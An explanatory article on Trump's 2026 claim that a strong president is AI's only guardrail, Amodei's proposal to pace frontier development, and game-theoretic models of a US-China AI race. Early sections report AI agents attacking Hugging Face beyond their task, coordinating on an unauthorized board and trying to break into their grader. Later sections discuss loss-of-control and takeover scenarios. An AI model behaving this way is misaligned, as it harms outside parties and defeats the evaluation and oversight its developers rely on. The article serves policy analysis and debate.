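# Trump's claim that AI needs no guardrail but a strong president, and the "whoever wins AI, wins" argument

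## What Trump said in September 2026 and what he was answering

On 14 September 2026, US President Donald Trump used his social network, Truth Social, to reject new controls on artificial intelligence. In this debate, a "guardrail" is any rule, test, technical limit or oversight body meant to keep AI from causing serious harm. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the country already has one. He also wrote that whoever wins AI wins, and that the doubts about AI please only China.

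Trump was answering the heads of the leading AI companies. Over the preceding weekend, several of them had called for slower development and asked the government to help arrange it. Industries seldom ask for limits on themselves, as Trump noted in one of his posts.

### The posts of 14 September

In the morning, Trump wrote the sentence that made the headlines: "The only control or 'guardrails' that AI needs is a STRONG AND SMART ...". He added that the United States has that "in spades". The sentence appears in the same words in reports by the Associated Press (*Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026, carried by ABC News), Reuters (*Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*, carried by KSL) and Axios (Scribner, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, 2026).

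Each report also quotes something the others leave out. Scribner includes the line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", after which Trump said that the United States leads China "and all others" and will continue to do so. The Reuters report on KSL includes his legal claim, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!", and his charge of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, the large computing sites that run AI. Trump also warned AI's critics, whom he called "Treasonists" and "Traitors", to "BEWARE!"

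As an example of the power he had in mind, Trump wrote that his administration had stopped AI "people" from doing bad or potentially bad things. He named "Dario (Anthropic!)", who he said was now pretending to be a "perfect little angel". Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The AP report on ABC News mentions as background that the Pentagon had tried to label Anthropic a security risk and that the government had temporarily banned one of its more advanced models.

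Trump posted more during the day. In one post, which the AP quoted in Newsday's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he attributed the concerns to the United States leading "by a lot", and wrote "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" The goose is presumably the AI build-out, which the AP says has supplied a large share of economic growth in his second term. In another he called "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" a "HOAX". He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

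Late in the afternoon he posted three more times in under twenty minutes. Raw Story, a partisan outlet hostile to him, gives the order of the posts in *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026). First he described AI's critics as "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" who would turn out to be working for people without the country's interests at heart. Then he named himself the "Hoax Buster" and mocked the idea of robots marching into cities. In the last post he compared the warnings to global warming, the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, and blamed them on "Radical Left Dumocrats". That label poorly describes the people who had started the argument, among them Elon Musk.

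### What Amodei had asked for

Amodei had published his essay two days earlier, on Saturday 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies building frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, should improve them more slowly so that work on preventing harm has time to catch up. Amodei gives two reasons why he came to this view in the preceding months.

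One is speed. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems have become good at building the next generation of AI systems, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He thinks that, unchecked, it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. He made the same point on television, telling CBS News that the industry needs serious safeguards (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign that we need to slow down"*, 2026).

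The other reason is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step) attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were trying to do better on a cybersecurity test. Early accounts mentioned one or two agents, but METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, investigated and found many more. According to the Washington Examiner's summary of the findings, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 700 agents attacked the company directly over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board.

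Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but the agents' behavior troubles him. They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. He calls this misalignment, meaning that the systems pursued something other than what their makers intended, and he distinguishes it from capability. He thinks a more capable swarm with the same disposition could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. An outside investigation supports the account of what happened in July, but the botnet takeover is a forecast.

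The plan itself is milder than the word "slowdown" suggests. Pacing, as Amodei uses the term, does not mean halting the training of models. Companies would take the time they need to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He sets out three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access of the kind an employee has. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the bank. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once and called on governments to require it of the other frontier companies.
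2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support, presumably because competitors who agree to hold back can fall foul of antitrust law.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify that the parties keep to it.

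Amodei also addresses the old objection that nobody would know what to do with the extra time if AI development slowed down. He thinks this was right in 2023, when thousands signed an open letter calling for a pause. That year's models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so looking for such dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models do show the relevant failures, so researchers can learn from them. He thinks even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

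Amodei is much closer to Trump on China than the posts suggest. Both men describe AI development as a contest between the United States and China, and both want the United States to stay ahead. Amodei holds that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party, where a lead is the time a rival needs to reach the leader's current level. He also agrees with Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger". Bauschard (2026) quotes and criticizes the passage in *The Race to What?*. Amodei would use part of the lead to work on safety, which Trump sees no reason to do.

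### The first replies

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, answered within hours. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", he wrote in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). He promised that OpenAI too would give independent evaluators employee-like access. Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, replied "Dario is right", which Grech (2026) used as the title of *Dario Is Right*. The trade press treated the agreement itself as news because the three men are competitors and rarely agree in public, as in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026).

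Altman addressed the race with China directly in a second post, quoted in an AP report on ABC News. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and that the companies would need the government's help with international coordination. This comes close to directly contradicting "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Trump wrote at most two days later.

The idea had been around since the summer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that the Hugging Face breach had led OpenAI to pause its model training, and that Altman had told a podcast that the world might have to pace AI development so that society could "harden" against new capabilities. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, over 1,300 employees of frontier companies called in July for the US government to build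 the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Amodei took his phrase from their petition. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared what was coming to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

It is unclear how firm the executives' support was. The promise to admit evaluators was definite but voluntary, and Musk committed himself to nothing by saying "Dario is right". Grech noted on 17 September that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the position since Trump attacked it. Trump also had the support of one prominent executive, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips AI runs on and who has called the risks overblown. On 14 September Trump phoned Huang during a podcast recording, and according to an AP report on ABC News, the two agreed on speakerphone that there was too much alarm.

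### Rules, orders and discretion

Amodei and Trump were also talking about different kinds of control. A rule sets out in advance what everyone in a given position must do. If Congress required every frontier company to admit outside evaluators, that duty would apply to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI alike, whoever was president and whatever the president thought of the company. Under presidential discretion, the president or officials acting for the president decide case by case what to do about a particular company or model. When Trump boasts of having stopped "Dario", he is describing discretion. Discretion can be fast and can cover cases that no legislator foresaw, but it requires somebody in the White House to notice the case and want to act.

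An executive order falls somewhere between the two. It is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it cannot by itself create duties for private companies. To do that, a president has to use a power that Congress has already granted. Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests. An order is also easy to undo. Trump revoked Biden's when he returned to office. He did not issue a fuller one of his own until June 2026, more than sixteen months later, according to the AP report on ABC News.

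### How Trump's position had developed

Trump had already said most of what he wrote on 14 September, though less sharply.

- In January 2025 he revoked Biden's order.
- In July 2025, in a speech on AI policy, he described AI as a race and declared that "America is going to win it".
- In December 2025, the month in which he signed an order against state AI laws, he said there was "only going to be one winner".
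- In July 2026 he allowed that AI needed "some guardrails", but "as little as possible".
- On 13 September 2026, a day after Amodei's essay, reporters at his golf resort in Ireland asked him whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that", he said, according to the AP report that ABC News ran as *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were bringing up "things that won't happen", and said twice that whoever wins AI wins.

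Trump has consistently described AI as a race, but his claims about it have become stronger. In July 2025 he promised victory. By December he was saying that only one side could win. By September 2026 he was saying that the country that wins AI "wins" in general, not only in AI. Throughout, he has said that the United States is ahead or will finish ahead.

His view of guardrails moved the other way. In July 2026 he wanted few of them, on 13 September he could imagine some, and by the next morning he said the only one needed was the president. The change within a day may be less than a reversal, since none of the earlier remarks named a rule he would accept, and each left the amount of control up to him. The AP's reporters connected the posts with his 2016 line, "I alone can fix it."

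What he said about danger changed more clearly. On the Sunday in Ireland, according to the AP's summary on ABC News, he said that winning would itself help to deal with the technology's risks, which implies that there are some. On the Monday he called the risks a hoax. He also went from describing his opponents only as "negative forces" in Ireland to attacking the head of an American AI company by name a day later.

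### The claims inside the posts

The posts are invective for the most part, but they contain at least six claims that evidence could support or undermine.

- *One winner takes all.* This requires more than being first. The country that gets there first must gain an advantage that the other cannot later close. Bauschard points out that a country can lead in model benchmarks, cyber defense, robotics, drones or the use of AI in factories, and that these leads need not belong to the same country.
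- *The United States leads.* Here there are measurements, in months, and the answer can depend on what one measures.
- *Restraint helps China.* This holds if American companies slow down by more than their lead while China does not slow at all. It is much less obvious for a measure such as embedded evaluators, which might cost very little time.
- *Existing powers suffice.* This is a question of law, and partly one of timing. Criminal law mostly operates after somebody has done harm, and the harms that Amodei describes might leave little to prosecute.
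- *The president's judgment can replace new rules.* A president might hold every power necessary and still use it badly, or too late, or only against companies he dislikes, so this claim can fail even if the previous one is true.
- *Catastrophic risk is a hoax.*

The last claim is hard to reconcile with the others. If there is no danger, AI needs no guardrail, not even a strong president, and Trump could not take credit for having stopped anything. He most plausibly means that ordinary misuse is real and the government can already deal with it, but that talk of AI destroying humanity is fantasy.

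That position has respectable support. Huang holds something like it, the July attack did little damage, and every account of a worse one is an extrapolation. The people sounding the alarm also have money at stake. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that when Anthropic's chief executive proposed that everyone slow down, the company was ahead in the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, with talk of a $30 trillion market. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported the same suspicion about an earlier warning, which came days after Anthropic had filed confidentially for its stock offering. To skeptics, such announcements can look like a business strategy that brings regulators to the frontier while Anthropic keeps racing toward it. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in the article,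 thought a pause "literally impossible" and named Musk as someone who would never slow down. His objection concerns whether a slowdown can happen and leaves open whether the danger is real. Karpf's conclusion does not support Trump either, since he wants governments to regulate the industry because he does not trust it to regulate itself.

"Hoax" is a stronger word than "exaggeration" because it implies that the people giving the warnings know they are false. The evidence for that is poor. Trump's own question about bankruptcy weakens the claim, because executives who expected regulation to ruin them would have no selfish reason to invent a case for it. Over 1,300 employees signed a request that could slow their own employers. In the week before the posts, two Anthropic researchers warned that AI could lead to human extinction in the not-too-distant future, as Reuters reported on KSL. Evan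 Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Somebody who wanted only to frighten the public would probably have left out the judgment about current models. The 10% figure is a personal estimate, and nobody has a method for checking it.

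Those who take the danger seriously also disagree about its size. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, argues that the risk of disaster depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern AI, and is not a fixed chance. The forecasters of the AI Futures Project think he is too hopeful. Lifland (2026), writing for them in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, takes Amodei to believe that a domestic slowdown could probably make the risk very small. Lifland thinks reducing the risk that much would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China allows, and would therefore probably require an agreement with Beijing.

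## The argument that whoever wins AI wins everything

Trump gave no argument for "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but other people had already worked one out. It has four premises:

1. The prize is decisive. The country that first builds sufficiently advanced AI can get its way with every other country from then on.
2. A small lead secures the prize, because the leader pulls away before anyone can catch up.
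3. Safety rules cost speed.
4. The rival will not restrain itself, whatever the United States does.

Anyone who accepts all four should be wary of even a minor guardrail, because a country delayed by a few months could lose everything. Someone who rejects the first can still want the United States to lead in AI, as people want their country to lead in aircraft or medicine, but has no reason to think that coming second would be ruinous.

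### The case for racing

In most versions of the argument, the winner is whoever first builds superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. The stage before it is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most such tasks about as well as people do. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage" for what the winner would gain, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays are probably the best-known argument for racing, expects a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024).

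*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that superintelligence could let one state dominate its rivals because it would speed up the invention of every other weapon. A state with what the paper calls "subnuclear dominance" might have a cyberweapon that wrecks another country's infrastructure all at once, but its rival could still retaliate with nuclear missiles. Trump's slogan would be literally true only if a state gained a "strategic monopoly" by removing that threat too, for example by locating every submarine and mobile launcher or by building a missile defense that nothing gets through.

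The second premise depends on AI that does AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if bottlenecks limited the overall speedup to a factor of ten, a decade of progress would fit into a year. If the United States reached this point six months before China, its systems would have made five years of progress at the old rate by the time China got there. China would still be six months behind if it then sped up just as much, but the gap in capability would be much larger. The leader might use that gap to stop the other from ever catching up.

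The third premise seems plausible, since testing takes time and occupies people who could be building the next model. Advocates of racing support the fourth by pointing to what Chinese companies say they will do. When prominent researchers called in October 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, cited Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. The institute argued that a halt by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports this objection and was written largely to answer it.

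Aschenbrenner adds the argument for racing that people worried about safety most often accept. A country with a "healthy lead" can "cash in" part of it at the critical moment and use the time to make its systems safe, whereas a country level with its rival has no time to spare. On this view, racing now makes caution possible later. Amodei's proposal to slow down by no more than the American lead relies on the same reasoning.

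### How racing changes the choice of safety

If safety precautions slow development, competitors will cut back on them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models by how much, and most later models build on it.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team builds a safe AI. The number *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with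 risk-taking, and when it is close to zero, the team that takes the fewest precautions wins.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so its expected payoff rises by *se*ε/µ. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = µ/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero once µ reaches *en*. This risk increases with the number of teams and the enmity between them, and decreases as skill plays a greater role.

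The other two cases give teams more information. In one, each team knows its own capability, and in the other, everybody knows everybody's. Putting µ = 2 into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
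| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, giving teams more information usually raises the risk. A team that doesn't know how skilled it is can't tell whether it needs to gamble, while one that knows it is weak can see that gambling is its only chance. When every team can also see the others' skill, a leader with a close rival has to gamble as well. But when µ and enmity are both low, it can be safer for everyone to know every team's skill than for each team to know only its own. Extra teams can also lower the risk if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill, because a weak and therefore reckless team is then less likely to win.

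When all teams have full information, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. At *e* = 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead runs a 70% risk of disaster, while a leader who is 1 ahead runs none and still wins. Trump has said both that the United States is ahead "by a lot" and that doubts about AI please only China, but in the model, a country that is far ahead is the one that can be careful and still win. The argument that America has no time for precautions would be stronger if its lead were small.

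The danger also depends on the country that is behind. In another race model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is far behind or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. A very hostile country that is close behind cuts corners in the hope of overtaking, and the danger to everyone falls if it catches up. Keeping a very hostile rival just behind could therefore be more dangerous than letting it catch up.

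Nobody knows the real values of µ or *e*, so the percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The 2013 model also leaves out theft, sabotage and everything that happens after somebody wins, and it treats safety only as something that slows development. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) disputes the last point, arguing that if the United States built unreliable AI into critical infrastructure, the resulting mistakes could weaken its international standing. This seems right about ordinary reliability, since an army gains nothing from a system that fails in use. It is less clearly right about precautions against losing control of AI, which might delay a system that already works well.

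### What the loser gets

A much smaller game shows how much depends on the first premise. Two states race to develop AI, and each chooses to go fast or be careful. A fast state beats a careful one, and if both choose the same speed, each wins half the time. The winner gets 100 and the loser gets *L*, unless there is a disaster, which leaves both with 0. A disaster happens with probability *d* if the winner went fast and never happens if the winner was careful.

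If both are careful, each can expect (100 + *L*)/2. A state that goes fast against a careful rival is certain to win and can expect 100(1 − *d*). So going fast pays when

100(1 − *d*) > (100 + *L*)/2, which simplifies to *L* < 100(1 − 2*d*).

If losing is worth nothing (*L* = 0), a perfectly selfish and rational state would race at any risk below 50%, accepting almost an even chance of destroying everything, itself included. If losing is worth 80, it would race only when the risk is below 10%.

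The slogan amounts to setting *L* at zero, because it implies that the loser ends up with nothing, as it would after a disaster. In the 2013 model the same assumption is *e* = 1. Some people would make *L* negative, treating defeat as worse than disaster, as in the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", which Hendrycks and colleagues recall. At *L* = −50, racing is the better choice up to a risk of 75%. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race could come to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. For comparison, they report that the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

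If the rival goes fast, however, a careful state is certain to lose and gets (1 − *d*)*L*, while a state that also goes fast gets (1 − *d*)(100 + *L*)/2. The factor (1 − *d*) is in both expressions because a fast-built AI wins either way, so it cancels. Going fast is then better whenever *L* is below 100, so both states going fast is always an equilibrium, however dangerous it is.

Here is what one state can expect when *d* is 20%, which puts the threshold for *L* at 60:

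| The state's choice | *L* = 0, rival careful | *L* = 0, rival fast | *L* = 80, rival careful | *L* = 80, rival fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 0 | 90 | 64 |
| Fast | 80 | 40 | 80 | 72 |

With *L* = 0, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by going fast whatever the other does, so both end up with 40 when they could have had 50. Inspections alone would not help, since a state that knew its rival was being careful would still want to race. With *L* = 80, it is a trust dilemma, in which each state does best by matching its rival, so both being careful is an equilibrium as well as both going fast. With these numbers, a state does better by being careful if it thinks the chance that its rival is careful is above 44%, and a treaty with decent verification might give it that much confidence.

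The game favors racing by assuming that two racers are no more dangerous than one, whereas in the 2013 model close competition makes everyone more reckless. If a lone racer runs a 15% risk and two racers drive each other to 30%, then with *L* = 80 being careful is the better choice even against a fast rival, by 68 to 63. With *L* = 0, racing is still much better.

Trump himself calls the catastrophic risk a hoax, which sets *d* at zero and makes going fast the better choice at every *L* below 100. An ordinary commercial advantage would then be enough to justify speed, even without a decisive prize. The slogan matters only to people who think the danger is real and want to race anyway.

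Roussel and colleagues make the game more realistic by letting a catastrophe be worse than losing. They measure its harm, *C*, in multiples of the value of winning, and they assume a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, at the lower level of technological uncertainty they consider, a joint pause is stable under their formulas once *C* passes about 1.6. Above about 8.9, a state should pause even if its rival races on. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Counting human extinction as ten times as bad as winning is good would put *C* at 10, above all four thresholds.

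The same paper describes "Subversion", a situation that cannot arise in the symmetrical game. The leader fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, so it pauses, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races. American advocates of racing expect China to do this. Whether it happens depends on how bad the laggard thinks a catastrophe would be, and Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are taking that harm more seriously. Their evidence is a little dated, as it includes Biden's 2023 order, which has been revoked.

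### Whether anyone can collect the prize

Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, they say, AI would have to improve suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, or the loser could still threaten to retaliate. They argue that under those conditions a race is dangerous at every stage.

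The first danger is war. A nuclear power that understood what was coming would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centers before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways around this:

- The rival does not realize what is at stake, but then it is not racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
- The United States keeps the project secret, which is hard to do with huge data centers and their power supply.
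- The rival thinks it can win the race itself, but then the race must be very close, and the lead that was supposed to pay for safety does not exist.

If the project survives that stage, its owners have to control the system they have built. A system that could defeat every army on Earth would be the most dangerous kind to lose control of, and a sudden leap would leave the least time to learn how to control it. Even if they kept control, democracy would be in danger, because the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens that the United States would have over China. That would make a coup much easier.

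Katzke and Futerman conclude from this that the race is a trust dilemma. Their payoff table contains an error, because as printed each state does better to cooperate whatever the other does, which leaves no dilemma. Swapping the payoffs in the two cells where only one state cooperates makes the table match their text. Mutual restraint then gives each state 10, a race gives each 1, and a lone racer gets 2 while the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do so. This is a very low threshold, but it is calculated from invented numbers.

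The conclusion also requires that a state prefer mutual restraint to racing *alone*. Showing that racing is terrible for both sides is not enough, because that is true of a prisoner's dilemma too. Katzke and Futerman can claim this preference only if a lone racer would probably be attacked, lose control or lose its democracy, so their argument is only as strong as those three predictions. They concede that a state can rationally risk everyone's survival. In their example, the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. A government that considers a Chinese victory as bad as extinction would build it.

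*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is more hawkish but reaches a similar verdict on the race for monopoly. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI and has long argued that America must beat China in AI. They want the United States to compete hard in chips, drones and the use of AI throughout the economy, but they think a bid for monopoly would fail because rivals would sabotage it. A rival could start with spying and bribed insiders, then corrupt training runs, then launch cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, and finally fire missiles at the data centers. Burying the data centers would make construction take three to five times as long and would still not stop hackers or insiders. The paper calls this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual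 assured destruction of the nuclear age.

Hendrycks and colleagues also dismiss the approach closest to Trump's posts, a "hands-off" strategy, as neither credible nor coherent from a national security point of view. They say its supporters want no requirements on AI companies, not even tests for weapons capabilities, for fear that China will win.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence through the threat of sabotage would slow both sides, but doubts that it would stop them for good and adds that it could end in military escalation. If companies made their projects very resistant to cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity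 that looks harmless. Politicians may well regard superintelligence as science fiction until quite late. They would be most likely to act if they could see that a rival's AI was already improving itself rapidly.

Winning the AI race may matter less than both the racers and their critics assume. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues discuss, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. Others expect spies to make any advantage short-lived. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) records a dispute among specialists over whether AGI would change the nuclear balance at all or would mainly make destructive tools more widely available. If Fearon is right, the losing country keeps its deterrent and therefore its independence, and *L* is well above zero. Rendall and colleagues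 reply that nobody can be confident about what a superintelligence could do. They also point out that even the fear of losing its deterrent could make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

### What advocates of racing reply

The most practical reply is that a moratorium would be hard to verify. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a race for monopoly but agree with its supporters on this point. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, such as hacking, and that each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. Katzke and Futerman think this sets too high a standard for verification, which only has to detect cheating often enough to sustain trust. In their view, satellites could see the data centers that a superintelligence project would need, and inspectors could ignore the ordinary AI that businesses and armies use. Trying to police that AI would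 be hopeless and would expose military secrets.

The evidence seems to favor Katzke and Futerman for now and their opponents later. Satellites can find a large building but cannot show what its computers are doing. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, and Katzke and Futerman concede that such progress would make control harder. An agreement that is feasible this decade may therefore not be feasible in the next.

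Another reply is that speed could be stabilizing. Perry World House's contributors disagree about whether the greatest risk comes from the race or from the ambiguous period before AGI, when governments cannot tell who is ahead or what the technology will do. If the ambiguous period is worse, there is some reason to get through it quickly. This fits poorly with the 2013 model, in which ignorance was safest. But that model did not include the possibility of teams attacking one another, as governments could if they misjudged each other's strength.

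Rendall and colleagues raise two difficulties with Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead gives the United States time to work on safety. First, the country would somehow have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, and then either make Beijing accept its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government without intolerable losses. Second, it would have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. Given Trump's posts, the second difficulty alone means that Aschenbrenner's argument can't be used to defend him.

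### Races that begin with a mistake

Since it is an equilibrium for both states to go fast at any *L* below 100, they can end up racing merely because each believes that the other is. Much of the academic criticism of "race framing", which means describing AI development as a contest that either the United States or China will win, rests on this mechanism. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treat talk of a race as a risk in itself, separate from the risks of an actual race. They worry about corner-cutting on safety and governance and about a higher chance of conflict, and they look for ways of describing AI that would encourage countries to cooperate. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denies that there is an arms race in military AI, but warns that the perception of one could lead competitors to skimp on testing and field unsafe systems. More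 recently, Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reported that British contributors to a Cambridge essay collection had made the same point about self-fulfilling beliefs.

Some critics also blame the people who spread the idea. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to technology executives and investors, including Wang and Marc Andreessen, who used the prospect of Chinese dominance to argue against safety regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, says that American-linked actors almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. People with an interest in that story could still be right about China, but Rendall and colleagues note that groups with inside information and something to gain from competition have exaggerated foreign threats before.

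The "missile gap" is the classic case. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. American intelligence soon predicted that the Soviets could have as many as 500 such missiles by the early 1960s. The US Air Force, which would operate most of America's missiles, gave some of the highest estimates. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting about his rocket factories, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

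President Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed, but much of his evidence came from secret spy flights. Satellite photographs then showed that the gap was in America's favor. In September 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25, and even that was probably too high. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for the Soviet Union's inferiority, and the Soviet Union then built up its forces, catching up around the end of the decade. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, said in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal.

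This history can be reconciled with the finding that information makes races more dangerous, though the two seem to conflict. The uninformed teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model know that they lack information, and none has reason to think it is behind. American officials in the late 1950s also lacked information, but they treated an alarming guess as if it were a count. In the model, that is closer to a team that believes it knows a strong rival is close.

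Supporters of racing can fairly point out that estimates can also be wrong in the other direction. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely test its first atomic bomb in 1953, but the test took place in August 1949. AI capabilities are also harder to assess than missile arsenals, as Rendall and colleagues note, because capability tests are imprecise and often measure the wrong thing. Analysts could tell from a photograph how many missiles a launch site could fire, but they can't tell how good the AI in a data center is that way.

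## How far ahead the United States is and what it has agreed with China

Several groups have estimated the American lead by testing the models that companies release. All of them find the United States ahead, with estimates ranging from about three months to about ten. Whether that is "a lot", as Trump wrote, depends on what the country wants to do with the lead.

### The lead in months

Most American frontier models are closed, meaning the company keeps the model on its own computers and customers use it over the internet. The leading Chinese companies mostly publish open-weight models, meaning anyone can download the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training), run the model and alter it. The gap between the best open and best closed models is therefore a rough measure of the gap between the two countries.

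The usual way to measure how far open models trail closed ones is to take a new open model, find the earliest closed model that scored equally well, and count the months between their releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* does this with an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that combines several tests into one score. The widest gap in the series is 9.8 months, between Claude 3 Opus and DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024. The narrowest is 2.2 months, for the later DeepSeek V4 Pro. By mid-2026 the best open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 3.4 months behind.

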